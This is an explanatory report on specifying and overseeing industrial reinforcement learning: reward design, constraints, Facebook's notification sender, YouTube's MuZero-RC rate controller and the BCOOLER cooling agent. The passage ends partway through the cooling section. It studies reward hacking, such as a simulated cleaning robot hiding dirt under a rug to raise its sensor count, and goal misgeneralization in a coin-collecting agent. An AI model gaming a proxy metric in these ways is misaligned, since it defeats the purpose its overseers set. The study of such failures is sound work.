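# How reinforcement learning systems used in industry are specified and overseen

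## What is a reinforcement learning optimizer, and where is one in use?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a method of training software by trial and feedback. Engineers choose a number, the software tries actions, and a learning algorithm shifts its behaviour toward whatever raises that number over time. The method first drew wide attention through games such as backgammon and Go, and companies now also use it to decide which phone notifications to send, how much to bid for an advertisement, how finely to compress a frame of video, and how cold to keep the water in a building's cooling plant. A system trained this way is an optimizer because training selects whatever behaviour scores best, including behaviour nobody had in mind when choosing the number. The system's specification consists of that number, the limits placed on the system, and the actions available to it.

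### States, actions, rewards and returns

A toy example shows the parts of a reinforcement learning system. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) simulates a cleaning robot on a floor of 25 cells. Four cells are dirty and one holds a disposal bin. The *state* is the condition of every cell, the robot's position and whether it is carrying dirt. The six *actions* are four moves, vacuuming, and covering the dirt with a rug. Training changes the *policy*, the rule that maps each state to an action. After each action the robot receives a *reward*. A cheap sensor counts the cells that do not look dirty, and the robot earns a point when the count rises by one. Osei also added a small guidance term to the reward to speed up learning.

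The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a whole run, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$$

Osei set γ to 0.95. A point earned at the first step then counts in full and a point earned at the eleventh counts about 0.60, so a run that clears one cell at each of those steps has a return of 1.60. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over all possible chance outcomes. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, interpret γ as the probability that the process continues for another step, which gives a planning horizon of roughly 1/(1 − γ), here 20 steps. They also note that RL is unnecessary when actions have no effect on later states, because each decision can then be made separately. Statisticians call this simpler problem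 a contextual bandit.

Osei's robot finished with a sensor reading of 23 out of a possible 24, but it had covered dirt with the rug and put none in the bin. The sensor count was a proxy metric, a measurable quantity that stands in for the outcome people want. The robot raised it in a way that defeated its purpose, which researchers call reward hacking. Osei then added a penalty for every covered cell and for ending a run with undelivered dirt. The retrained robot used no rugs and delivered two of the four units of dirt. Its training data also contributed to the change. Half of every batch consisted of recorded examples of genuine cleaning, and in an earlier version, where new data overwrote those examples, performance slid back toward that of the first robot. The published tallies for the first robot do not quite reconcile, since a final reading of 23 implies three cleared cells and the tally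 lists two. The example illustrates the vocabulary, but it covers only one small grid with one layout and is not evidence about industry.

### Writing limits into the problem

Most industrial problems come with limits as well as a goal. The standard formulation keeps the two apart:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_{k,t}\Big] \le q_k \ \text{ for each limit } k$$

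The problem is to find the policy π with the highest expected return among those whose expected total cost of each kind, *c*, stays within its allowance, *q*. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) applies this to a simulated factory that can run on cheap dirty energy or expensive clean energy under a carbon budget of 31.35. A policy trained on profit alone earned 257.8 and emitted 99.08, about three times the budget. A policy trained with the carbon limit earned 178.4 and emitted 28.44. The highest possible profit within the budget was 186.4.

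The algorithm enforced the limit by subtracting a penalty for each ton of carbon from the reward. It raised the penalty while the policy was over budget and lowered it when the policy was under. At the exact solution the penalty is 1.20 per ton, which is also the extra profit that one more ton of allowance would bring. A limit and a penalty are therefore closely related mathematically, but people who set a limit can specify the quantity of carbon directly, without having to guess the penalty that would produce it.

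The limit in this formula holds only on average. Rawat's emissions figure is a mean over ten training runs with a standard error of 3.60, a spread wide enough that some of the ten policies probably exceeded the budget. When an event must never happen, engineers put stricter limits around the policy. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes two such limits on the heating network of a research factory in Darmstadt. For three hours after a combined heat and power unit starts, the software blocks any command to stop it. This is called an action constraint, and a program can check it before the command takes effect. The water in the buffer tank must also stay between 45 and 85 °C during production. This is an observation constraint, which can't be checked in advance with certainty because the temperature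 depends on many commands and can only be predicted when the policy acts. If the tank leaves its range, the system switches to a fallback, in which the incumbent controller, the rule-based program that made the decisions before the learned system arrived, takes over until the temperature recovers.

### Wrong reward, missing constraint, bad learning

When a trained system behaves badly, the remedy depends on the cause, which may be an error in the reward itself. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) sorts such errors into three kinds: giving the right considerations the wrong relative weight, measuring a consideration by the wrong quantity, and measuring it over the wrong scope. In its simulated traffic problem, where the aim was a short commute, setting the penalty on lane changes too low hurt performance on the true objective, but setting the penalty on acceleration too low did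 not. Both were errors of weight, and a reader could not have told from the written reward which one mattered.

A missing constraint is a different fault. In Rawat's factory, the profit figure was accurate, and the policy trained without a carbon budget did maximize profit. Its emissions were a side effect, a consequence that the specification neither required nor prohibited. The fix is to add a carbon budget and leave the profit measure unchanged.

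An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a game-playing agent that was rewarded only for collecting a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When researchers moved it, the agent ran to the end of the level and ignored the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses the term in its title for a system that competently pursues the wrong goal even though its specification is correct. According to *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), this tends to happen when several possible goals fit the training situations equally well. Moving the coin around during training might have helped the agent, but rewriting the reward would not have. A system can also have a faulty reward and misgeneralize, in which case fixing one problem leaves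 the other in place.

### Facebook's notification sender

In a working product, the policy is a small part of the system. The fullest public description of the other parts is of Horizon, a platform that Facebook built for its own products and released as open source in 2018. *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) explains the platform using the example of software that decides whether to send a push notification to someone's phone.

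Facebook had been filtering notifications with models that predicted how likely a person was to click. Click predictions are a poor measure of what a notification adds. Facebook's announcement of the platform gives the example of someone who opens the app several times a day and would have seen the post anyway. The RL version treats each person's candidate notifications as a sequence. The state describes the person and the candidate notification, and the policy either sends or drops it.

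Everything starts from the log. For each decision the serving software records the state, the action, the other actions available, and the probability with which the system then in charge took that action. Metrics such as later interactions may arrive hours or days afterwards, and a key attached to each record lets engineers join them on. Horizon stores these metrics and no reward. The engineer supplies a list of weights when training begins, and the reward is the weighted sum:

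$$R = w_1 M_1 + w_2 M_2 + \dots$$

Changing the system's objective therefore requires new reward weights and another training run, but not rebuilding the data. For notifications, Gauci and colleagues mention rewards for interactions and activity on Facebook and a penalty for sending a notification, but they don't give the weights.

The example below uses made-up weights and probabilities to show what the weights do. Suppose an interaction with the post is worth 1, a visit to the app that day is worth 0.5, and sending is worth −0.2.

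| Person and action | Chance of interaction | Chance of visit | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent visitor, drop | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.30 + 0.475 = 0.775 |
| Frequent visitor, send | 0.35 | 0.97 | 0.35 + 0.485 − 0.2 = 0.635 |
| Rare visitor, drop | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.07 |
| Rare visitor, send | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.15 + 0.20 − 0.2 = 0.15 |

A filter based on predicted interaction would favour the frequent visitor, who scores 0.35 to the rare visitor's 0.15. The reward favours the rare visitor instead, because the notification changes little for someone who was coming anyway. If the penalty were 0.3 instead of 0.2, sending to the rare visitor would be worth 0.05, less than dropping the notification, so neither person would receive one. The real model is a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the total discounted return that follows each action. It can therefore also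 count effects that appear weeks later, if one of the chosen metrics captures them.

The policy subtracts the estimated value of dropping a notification from that of sending it, converts the difference to a number between 0 and 1, and sends if the result reaches a threshold. (Rawat writes the rule as a probability of sending, but the original uses a cutoff.) A separate feedback controller, of the proportional-integral-derivative type common in industrial plants, keeps adjusting the threshold so that the mix of sends and drops stays close to that of the previous system. Gauci and colleagues call this an implementation trick, but it acts much like a limit on the number of notifications. In the invented example, a larger penalty lowers the estimated advantage of sending by the same amount for everybody. If the controller then moves the threshold to restore the old rate, the same people get the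 same notifications as before. Over many steps the two changes no longer cancel exactly, because the penalty also affects the estimates for later decisions, but the controller is still mainly what keeps the volume steady. Facebook stated that relevance improved without more notifications going out, and the second part of that result is what the controller was there to enforce.

### From old logs to live traffic

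Textbook RL begins with random actions, which Facebook ruled out for a product of its size. Instead, the first policy learns from the logged decisions of the system it will replace, which is called off-policy learning. Engineers use the same logs to estimate how well the policy would perform before anyone is exposed to it. The simplest estimator weights each logged decision by how much more or less often the new policy would make it. If the old system sent a certain kind of notification one time in five and the new policy would send it three times in five, each record of such a send counts three times. Horizon runs six estimators of this general kind, some of which add a learned model of the reward. On one Facebook dataset, they estimated the new policy's cumulative reward at 1.5 to 1.8 times that of the old one.

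Such estimates can be badly wrong. Rawat tested three estimators on a simulated pricing problem in which the true values of six candidate policies were known. With a log of randomly assigned discounts, the model-based estimator's ranking had a correlation of −0.04 with the true ranking, and the reweighting method effectively relied on one or two of the 500 recorded runs for most candidates. The best policy offered no discounts, which created market conditions that the log hardly contained. When the log came from seven different past pricing policies, the model-based correlation rose to 0.70. The old data had to cover the situations that the new policy would create, and randomizing individual decisions had not achieved this.

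The live test is therefore decisive. At Facebook, a policy that passes the offline check goes to a fraction of traffic in an A/B test, in which the old and new systems each handle part of the traffic or time. Gauci and colleagues report that the notification policy started level with the old system and pulled ahead as it retrained each day on data from its own decisions. They attribute this to a known weakness of learning from records of another system's decisions: the model can assign unrealistic values to actions that rarely appear in the records. They describe the final gain as significant but give no figure. For a related system, which notifies the administrators of Facebook pages, they report that daily, weekly and monthly metrics rose without a loss of notification quality. Quality, measured for instance by the click-through rate, was a guardrail metric, one that must not get worse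 while the main one improves. They do not report, for either system, how many people switched notifications off.

Because the policy is retrained daily, the version in service a month after a test is not quite the one that passed. Facebook therefore ran the offline evaluation on every new version, with an optional automatic alert to engineers if performance differed radically from the previous version's. People oversee the notification sender by choosing the weights, holding the sending rate steady, staging the release and watching for jumps between versions, but they do not review individual notifications.

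### Where companies have deployed it

Many papers with "real-world" in the title report results from a simulator or a replay of historical data. Rawat's survey counts only the few deployments with documentation of what the learner controlled, how it reached production, what guardrails and fallbacks surrounded it, and how its effect was measured.

| Field | System | What the learned part decides | Evidence from use |
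|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | YouTube | Which videos join a shortlist that another model ranks | A/B tests |
| Recommendation | Taobao (Alibaba) | A score for new items, mixed with the existing click prediction | One-week A/B test |
| Notifications | Facebook | Send or drop | A/B test, no figure given |
| Advertising | Meta | A couple of dozen parameters in an existing bidding rule | Two one-week A/B tests |
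| Advertising | Alibaba | An hourly setting for a bidding formula | A/B tests |
| Ride-hailing | DiDi | The future value of a driver's location, fed to an existing matcher | A/B test in five cities |
| Stock control | DeepStock (Alibaba) | Order quantities | Pilot, then company comparisons |
| Video compression | MuZero-RC (DeepMind, YouTube) | One compression setting per frame | Company statement |
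| Building cooling | BCOOLER (DeepMind, Trane) | Targets and on-off switches for existing controllers | Pilot at two sites |
| Chip layout | AlphaChip (Google) | Where components go in a draft layout | Company statement |
| Language models | InstructGPT (OpenAI) | The model's behaviour, shaped before release | Human preference ratings |

Rawat treats the last two rows as a different kind of evidence because the learning ends before the product ships and no RL controller runs in service. The survey also describes pricing trials at Tmall, Alibaba's online marketplace, and at a Chinese hotel chain. It leaves out Google's data-centre cooling for lack of a public primary source showing that an RL controller ran it. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, add two systems that are not in Rawat's table. Since 2021, Lyft has matched drivers to riders with a system that updates itself from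 live outcomes, and it credits the system with more than $30 million a year in extra revenue. Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers, releases a retrained model about every two hours. Both are unusual, since most deployed policies stop learning when they go into service and stay fixed until someone retrains them, a practice Behdin and colleagues criticize.

The third column of the table shows that the learned part usually decides very little. At DiDi, a conventional algorithm still assigns the drivers, and at Meta, only the tuned parameters go live, while the neural networks stay in the training system. This narrow scope limits the damage a bad policy can do and leaves a trusted existing system to fall back on, but the consequences can still be large. DiDi's matcher handles tens of millions of orders a day. Each DeepStock decision is a single order quantity, but the system sets these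 quantities for more than a million combinations of product and warehouse, so it effectively runs the whole replenishment operation.

### How far to trust a reported result

The evidence behind these systems varies in strength. A live A/B test is the strongest because the old and new systems run under the same conditions, though it covers only the metrics the company chose to track and the weeks the test lasted. A pilot is a live trial at a few sites or on a few products. It may have a proper control, as the cooling trials did by switching between old and new controllers every day, but its reliability depends heavily on who picked the sites. Alibaba's first stock-control trial covered a tenth of its international products, and Rawat calls the selection cherry-picked. A company statement gives a result without enough detail about the method for an outsider to check it. DeepMind's report of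 a 4% saving in bitrate on part of YouTube's traffic is a company statement, regardless of the quality of the published laboratory tests behind the system.

Simulation, including replays of historical data, is the weakest evidence for claims about the world. Rawat finds that gains against live controls range from a fraction of a percent to a few percent, while gains in simulations and replays are tens of percent or more. This contrast is slightly overstated, since the same chapter records live gains of 9% and 13% in cooling and 11.8% in hotel revenue per room. But those gains come from pilots, and the large platforms' own A/B tests mostly fit the pattern.

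Lademann and colleagues tested the same RL policy on the same heating network, first in simulation and then on the real plant. Over 90 simulated days, the RL controller had a lower operating cost than the factory's rules, at 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour against 8.8, and kept the water slightly closer to its target temperature. Over three days on the real plant, it cost more than the rules, at 8.6 cents against 8.3, and the temperature shortfall was 3.5 degrees against 1.1. Three days is a short trial, and the two controllers started from different conditions. But the advantage in cost and temperature control did not carry over even though the engineers had calibrated their simulator on measurements from the same plant, with errors of about 5 or 6% in energy use.

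## What was YouTube's video encoder rewarded for, and did picture quality follow?

The heating controller in Darmstadt lost its advantage when it moved from the simulator to the plant. Video compression largely avoids that problem because an encoder is software, so engineers can train a controller on the same program it will later run in. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, did this with MuZero-RC, which decides how heavily to compress each frame of a YouTube video. It is harder to establish whether the number the controller learned to raise measures what viewers see.

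### One setting per frame, one limit per video

YouTube compresses many of its videos in a format called VP9. The standard open-source encoder for VP9 is libvpx. For every frame, the encoder needs a quantization parameter (QP), a whole number from 0 to 255 that sets how coarsely it rounds the picture data. A lower QP preserves more detail but uses more bits. Engineers call choosing these numbers rate control.

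The operator sets a target bitrate for the whole video. At 512 kilobits per second (kbps), a five-second clip can use 2,560 kilobits. If it opens with a person talking and ends with a football match, a controller that uses 2,000 kilobits on the first part leaves 560 for the match, and the players will blur. Early choices also affect later frames because the encoder stores most frames as differences from a few reference frames. Extra bits for a reference frame can improve all the frames built on it, and compressing it badly makes them worse.

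In *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022) replaced libvpx's hand-written rate-control rules with a neural network and left the rest of the encoder unchanged. The encoder first runs through the whole video to gather statistics, such as how much movement each frame contains. It then encodes the frames in order. Before each one, the network receives those statistics, the bits and quality of the frames already encoded, the type of the next frame and the target, and it returns a QP. Any QP yields a playable VP9 video, so a bad policy can waste bits or reduce picture quality but can't break the file.

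The training algorithm, MuZero, had earlier mastered chess, Go and Atari games without being given the rules. It learns a model of what its choices lead to and uses that model to search for good sequences of choices. During training, MuZero-RC ran 200 simulated look-aheads before choosing each QP. That would be too slow for everyday encoding, so in the tests the controller skipped the search and used the QP that the network gave the highest probability.

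The measure of quality was peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), expressed in decibels:

$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10}\left(\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}\right)$$

MSE, the mean squared error, is the average squared difference between the pixels of the original video and those of the compressed one. An MSE of 65 gives a PSNR of about 30 dB, and halving the error adds about 3 dB. The formula weights all pixels equally, whether they are in the dark corner of a frame or in the middle of a face. The agent had to maximize the PSNR of the finished video while keeping the bitrate at or below the target. This is a constrained problem like Rawat's factory with its carbon budget, except that nothing is discounted and a single reward arrives at the end of the video.

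### Why a single penalty weight failed

One price per ton of carbon was enough for the factory because there was only one factory and one budget, but a rate controller has to handle thousands of different videos at many different targets.

Suppose, for example, that the penalty is 0.5 dB for every 100 kbps. A policy that maximizes quality minus penalty will keep adding bits as long as another 100 kbps raises quality by more than 0.5 dB. In a clip of someone sitting still, the gains might fall below that level at 200 kbps, so with a target of 512 kbps the policy leaves most of the budget unused. In a clip of a crowd in the rain, another 100 kbps might still add 1 dB at 512 kbps, so the policy exceeds the target. A higher penalty would fix the second clip but make the first worse, and a lower one would do the reverse. Each combination of video and target needs its own penalty weight, and nobody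 knows the right one for a new upload.

Mandhane and colleagues trained a MuZero agent with the penalty method to check this. After several rounds of tuning, they got a stable version, but it needed on average 256% more bits than libvpx for the same PSNR. It was more than 5% over the target in 25.5% of cases, within 5% of it in only 0.7%, and more than 5% under it in the remaining 74%. The example would lead one to expect this split, with some videos far over and most far under. Since this was one agent, trained by a team that was proposing a different method, the result is good evidence that the penalty method was hard to use here but weaker evidence that no version of it could work.

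### The self-competition reward

The replacement compares each encoding with the agent's own earlier encodings of the same video at the same target. For every such pair, the training software stores two running averages. One is of PSNR, *P*. The other is of overshoot, *O*, which is the bitrate minus the target and is therefore negative when the video comes in under. The return for a new attempt is

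$$G = S \cdot \text{sgn}(P_{\text{new}} - P_{\text{avg}}) \;-\; \text{sgn}\big(\max(O_{\text{new}}, 0) - \max(O_{\text{avg}}, 0)\big)$$

The function sgn gives +1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. The first term compares quality. *S* equals 1 when both the past average and the new attempt are within the target, and 0 otherwise. The second term compares overshoot and counts anything under the target as zero, so it is zero when both are within the target. Only one of the two terms can be nonzero at a time. The table shows the calculation for three invented attempts at a target of 512 kbps.

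| Case | Past average | New attempt | Quality term | Overshoot term | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target met, quality up | 36.0 dB, 10 kbps under | 36.4 dB, 4 kbps under | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Target newly exceeded | 36.0 dB, 10 kbps under | 37.0 dB, 6 kbps over | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Overshoot removed | 37.0 dB, 20 kbps over | 36.2 dB, 3 kbps under | 0 | +1 | +1 |

In the second case, quality rose by 1 dB, but the gain didn't count because the video went 6 kbps over its target. In the third, quality fell by 0.8 dB and the attempt still won. Quality affects the return only once the agent gets the video within its target. If overshoot were only penalized, a large enough gain in quality could make up for it.

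Each attempt is still compared only with past attempts, so one that is 8 kbps over the limit earns +1 if the average was 20 over. This lets the agent learn from difficult videos, where its first attempts may all exceed the limit, but a positive return does not mean that the video stayed within it.

Taking signs also puts all videos on one scale. A win by 0.01 dB and a win by 2 dB both count as 1, so a video whose PSNR is easy to change can't dominate the training. The standard rises as the agent improves. The new attempt counts for 90% of each updated average, so after the first case the stored quality becomes 0.1 × 36.0 + 0.9 × 36.4 = 36.36 dB, and the next attempt has to beat that. Mandhane and colleagues point out that their formula is equivalent to a penalty method with a weight of 1, provided the stored averages count as part of the state. So they kept the penalty but converted quality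 and overshoot into units that let one weight work for every video.

The paper does not make clear whether the team compared each new attempt with the past averages before or after updating them. Its prose describes comparing first, as the table does, but its pseudocode updates first. The order can change which behaviour earns a reward. Updating first would turn the third case from a win into a loss, because the stored overshoot would become 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × (−3) = −0.7, the past would count as compliant, and the attempt would lose on quality.

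A second version of the agent, called Augmented MuZero-RC, replaces PSNR in the quality comparison with

$$\text{PSNR} - 0.005 \times \text{overshoot}$$

Overshoot is negative below the target, so unused bits now count in an attempt's favour, and a bitrate 100 kbps lower counts the same as a 0.5 dB gain in PSNR. The team chose 0.005 because it is roughly the average rate at which extra bits raise PSNR across the training videos. This weight is fixed, like the one that failed before, but it applies only after the video has met its target, and small changes to it made no significant difference.

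### Savings by three measures of quality

The team trained on 20,000 short videos and tested on 3,062 five-second clips cut from a public collection of YouTube uploads, all at the modest resolution of 480p. The two agents and libvpx's default controller each encoded every clip at nine target bitrates between 256 and 768 kbps. This gives a curve of quality against bitrate for each controller. The Bjøntegaard delta rate (BD-rate) is the average difference in bitrate between two such curves at equal quality, over the range of quality both reach. A BD-rate of −5% means the same quality for 5% fewer bits.

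The result depends on the measure of quality. Besides PSNR, which the agents trained on, Mandhane and colleagues used two measures designed to reflect human perception more closely. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares local patterns of brightness and contrast. VMAF, which Netflix helped develop, combines several measurements in a model fitted to viewers' ratings.

| Measure of quality | Bits saved by MuZero-RC | Bits saved by Augmented MuZero-RC |
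|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 4.72% | 6.28% |
| SSIM | 3.68% | 5.11% |
| VMAF | 0.53% | 1.88% |

Picture quality only partly followed the reward. The augmented agent keeps most of its saving when quality is measured by SSIM instead of PSNR, but less than a third when it is measured by VMAF. The agents still made savings on all three measures, so on average they did not raise PSNR at the expense of SSIM or VMAF.

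An operator who cuts the bitrate by the full 6.28% keeps the same PSNR but gets a lower VMAF score, because VMAF stays level only for a cut of about 1.88%. The VMAF loss is probably small. At 512 kbps, the other 4.4 percentage points amount to about 23 kbps, which is worth roughly 0.1 dB of PSNR by the paper's average slope of PSNR against bitrate.

Mandhane and colleagues report no test in which people watched the clips, and VMAF only predicts ratings, so it is unclear whether viewers would notice a difference. The 1.88% saving is an average, so many individual videos could still have had losses. The figures also do not show why the VMAF saving is smaller. Training on PSNR may have led the agents to make improvements that barely affect VMAF, or libvpx's rules may already have been close to the best possible by VMAF. Training an agent on VMAF, which the paper suggests as future work, would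 help to tell these explanations apart.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. An overlapping team, Mao, Gu and colleagues, had already built a VP9 rate controller by imitation. In *Neural Rate Control for Video Encoding using Imitation Learning*, they used a slow evolutionary search to find near-optimal encodings and trained a network to copy them. They report a median bitrate reduction of 8.5% against libvpx. MuZero-RC's figure is a mean from a separate evaluation, so the two figures don't show which method is better. The later paper claims that MuZero-RC's training has the advantage of needing no examples to copy.

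### Overshoot and unspent bits

The agents kept to the target far better than libvpx did. The last column of the table below is calculated from the published figures by subtraction.

| Controller | Over target at all | More than 5% over | Within 5% of target | More than 5% under |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| libvpx | 64.0% | 6.1% | 71.3% | 22.5% |
| MuZero-RC | 20.3% | 2.0% | 84.1% | 13.8% |
| Augmented MuZero-RC | 16.1% | 2.3% | 70.1% | 27.6% |

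The learned controllers still exceeded the limit in a sixth to a fifth of cases. The limit affected them only through the reward during training, and the tested controller has no rule that stops an individual video from exceeding it. That is tolerable for this product, since Mandhane and colleagues say a small excess is acceptable in practice.

The augmented agent landed within 5% of the target in 70% of cases, against 84% for the plain version, and the share of videos well under the target doubled. (Rawat says both agents landed in that band more often than libvpx, but the augmented one did so slightly less often than libvpx.) This is worse under the problem as first stated, where more bits give better quality and the best policy uses the whole budget. The target had not changed, but the augmented reward included a small term that favored unused bits, so the agent left more of them unused.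 A streaming company that pays for bandwidth may be pleased with that, but someone who sets a target and expects the best picture that fits will get a slightly worse one.

### Live traffic and the slideshow problem

In February 2022, DeepMind's *MuZero’s first step from research into the real world* (2022) announced that the controller was running on a portion of YouTube's live traffic and had cut bitrate by an average of 4% across a large and diverse set of videos. But in an interview published the same day, Anton Zhernov, one of its developers, said that most YouTube videos used it, though not all (Kahn, 2022, *YouTube video streaming now using A.I. that mastered chess and Go*). Both statements can be true, and the actual share could be anywhere from just over half to nearly all.

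The 6.28% saving in the laboratory and the 4% saving on the real service can't be compared directly, so the difference doesn't show how much was lost in the move. The laboratory test covered five-second clips at 480p, and DeepMind did not give the lengths or resolutions of the live videos. It also did not state which version of the agent went live, how long the comparison ran, or which measure of quality it held equal. Without knowing the measure, it is hard to assess DeepMind's claim that the system saves bits "without quality degradation". If the measure was PSNR and the live agent resembled the one in the paper, a 4% saving would be about twice what was possible without lowering the VMAF score.

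Developers did find one fault that viewers could see. Chenjie Gu of DeepMind told Kahn that the controller did badly on slideshows. People watching a slideshow look at the still slides, but the controller often gave more bits to the brief transitions, where the picture changes most, and too few to the slides. Gu said this happened because the system doesn't understand how people experience video.

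PSNR can favour this behaviour. In an invented slideshow, 90 frames of slides have an MSE of 10 and 10 frames of transitions have an MSE of 200. The average is 29, which gives a PSNR of 33.5 dB. If the controller moves bits so that the slides worsen to 15 and the transitions improve to 120, the average falls to 25.5 and PSNR rises to 34.1 dB, even though the slides, which are the part people look at, have 50% more error. But if the encoder compresses a slide well once, that slide can serve as the reference for every frame until the next transition, and PSNR would then reward spending bits on it. The controller may therefore have learned poorly on an uncommon kind of video as well as having a flawed measure. The published accounts don't separate the two causes.

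YouTube's engineers wrote hard-coded rules for slideshows and, as far as the public record shows, did not change the reward. The rules were quick to write and left the controller's behaviour on other videos unchanged. However, such rules cover only the faults that somebody has noticed, and the controller's behaviour everywhere else still depends on the same measure. Kahn's article does not say how the engineers found the problem or whether viewers had already seen the results.

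Some of the controller's surprising choices were not faults. Engineers' rule of thumb was to give plenty of bits to both the first frame of a scene and a reference frame about ten frames later. The controller often favoured only one of them, and Gu said that for many videos the other did not need many bits. An unusual choice looks the same in the logs whether it is a discovery or a mistake, so someone has to check the resulting picture.

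### Monitoring, rollback and later history

The slideshow rules are the only documented correction. Neither DeepMind nor Mandhane and colleagues mention any monitoring after launch, any threshold at which YouTube would withdraw the controller, or who would make that decision. Supervision should be easier here than in most industrial uses of RL, because the operator can compress an on-demand video before anyone watches it, compare the result with the original by any measure, and encode the video again with the old controller if the result falls short. DeepMind has not said whether YouTube does this.

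The encoder's public code makes a fallback simple. The copy of libvpx in the Linux distribution Debian includes a file, *vpx_ext_ratectrl.h*, that defines how an outside program can take over rate control. If the program returns −1 instead of a QP, libvpx uses the QP given by its own rules. An engineer could therefore return control of a single frame, or every frame, to libvpx without replacing the encoder. The file does not mention MuZero-RC and is not evidence of what YouTube runs.

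Google DeepMind's *MuZero, AlphaZero, and AlphaDev* (2023) reported that since launch, MuZero had also begun to help decide how the encoder groups frames and which ones it uses as references. This saved more bits, but the company gave no figure and reported no new test of perceived quality. Grouping and reference decisions affect many frames at once, so an error in one can spread further than the effects of a poor QP on an ordinary frame.

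Google DeepMind's *AlphaZero and MuZero*, an undated company page, describes MuZero in the present tense as helping to compress YouTube videos, but gives no current saving or share of traffic. The Alliance for Open Media (2025), the industry group behind AV1, a newer format than VP9, has written a similar interface for outside rate controllers, with the same way of handing a frame back. Release notes on Searchfox (2026), a site for browsing source code, list it as an experimental feature added in May 2026. Nothing public connects it to MuZero. *YouTube streams may look better and buffer less* (McNeal, 2026) reports that YouTube plans to introduce AV1's successor, AV2, in early 2027, starting with its website. Mandhane and colleagues expect their method to work with other formats, but a network trained on libvpx's statistics and QPs would need retraining for a new encoder, and whoever retrains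 it would have to choose a measure of quality again.

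## How were building managers' limits turned into rules for a cooling system?

A cooling system's mistakes can overheat occupied rooms for an afternoon or wear out a compressor, and nobody can undo either. Building managers know from experience many things that the cooling must not do, but they have seldom had to write them as rules that a program could check. Writing those rules took up much of the work on BCOOLER, a reinforcement learning agent that DeepMind and Google tested with Trane, a supplier of building management systems. The researchers adapted its algorithm from one that Google had used in its data centres. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes live trials at a plant that cools several buildings on a university campus and at a complex with a shopping centre, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

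### How a chiller plant works

A chiller plant makes cold water for air conditioning. *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning* (Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues, 2022) describes it as two loops that exchange heat but no water. In the first, pumps send cold water into the building, where it absorbs heat from the air and returns warmer. Chillers, which work like large refrigerators, move that heat into the second, called the condenser loop. Outdoor cooling towers release the heat, mostly by evaporating some of the water.

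The software in charge of the plant chooses setpoints, which are target values such as chilled water at 44°F, and simple local controllers adjust the compressors, pumps and fans to reach them. Before BCOOLER, both sites used a set of hand-written rules, called a sequence of operations, to decide which machines to run and at what setpoints. BCOOLER took over most of those decisions and left the local controllers in place. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) calls this supervisory control and distinguishes it from designs in which the learned system tunes or replaces the local controllers.

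A cooling system can save energy by balancing the work of its chillers and tower fans. Colder condenser water makes the chillers' work easier, but the tower fans have to run faster to produce it. In the equations that Chervonyi and colleagues checked against a real plant, fan power rises with the cube of fan speed, so running a fan 10% faster takes 33% more power. The condenser water temperature that uses the least energy overall changes with the weather and the heat coming from the building. In Luo and colleagues' data, the old rules held the condenser water target constant, while BCOOLER varied it and set it lower on average.

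### A reward for energy and 83 limits

Every five minutes BCOOLER received 50 measurements, which the engineers had selected from 176, and returned an action with 12 parts. These included a temperature setpoint for each of three chillers, the flow of condenser water, and the number of pumps and cooling towers to run. The reward was the energy the plant used in those five minutes, with a minus sign in front. The task was again to find the policy with the highest expected return within limits, but here the limits applied at every step and not just on average:

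$$x \le a_t \le y \quad \text{and} \quad c(s_t, \dots, s_{t+h}) \le u$$

where *a* is the action, *x* and *y* are the bounds on it, and *c* is a quantity computed from the sensor readings over the next *h* steps, such as the highest temperature in a pipe.

This reward doesn't measure cooling, so a policy judged by it alone would do best by switching the plant off. The engineers and facility managers therefore had to express everything else that people want from a cooling system as limits, and they arrived at 83. Of these, 59 were action constraints on the commands themselves, such as a rule that keeps a chiller's setpoint at or below 42°F. The other 24 were observation constraints on what the sensors would read afterwards, such as a rule that the water in a certain pipe must not exceed 45°F.

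Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, reviewed 104 papers on field tests in buildings and found that the RL systems typically put comfort and equipment limits into the reward as penalties. Luo and colleagues found it very hard to get suitable penalty values from building managers, who had no reason to know how many kilowatt-hours one degree above 45°F was worth. BCOOLER instead kept each limit in the manager's own units and used it to rule out actions.

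Even so, some limits were awkward to write. One compared a temperature with a bound that a program had to recalculate from six other numbers, a mixture of measurements and values the manager had chosen. Luo and colleagues don't say what each number stands for, but their formula has the shape of a sliding limit with a tolerance and a ceiling:

$$T \le \min\big(\text{ceiling},\; \text{sliding value} + 3\big)$$

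A manager would say that the water can run warmer in mild weather, up to a point. Suppose the sliding value falls from 48°F when it is 60°F outside to 42°F when it is 80°F outside. At 70°F outside, it is 45°F. Adding the 3°F tolerance gives 48°F, which is below a ceiling of, say, 50°F.

### From 100,000 candidates to one action

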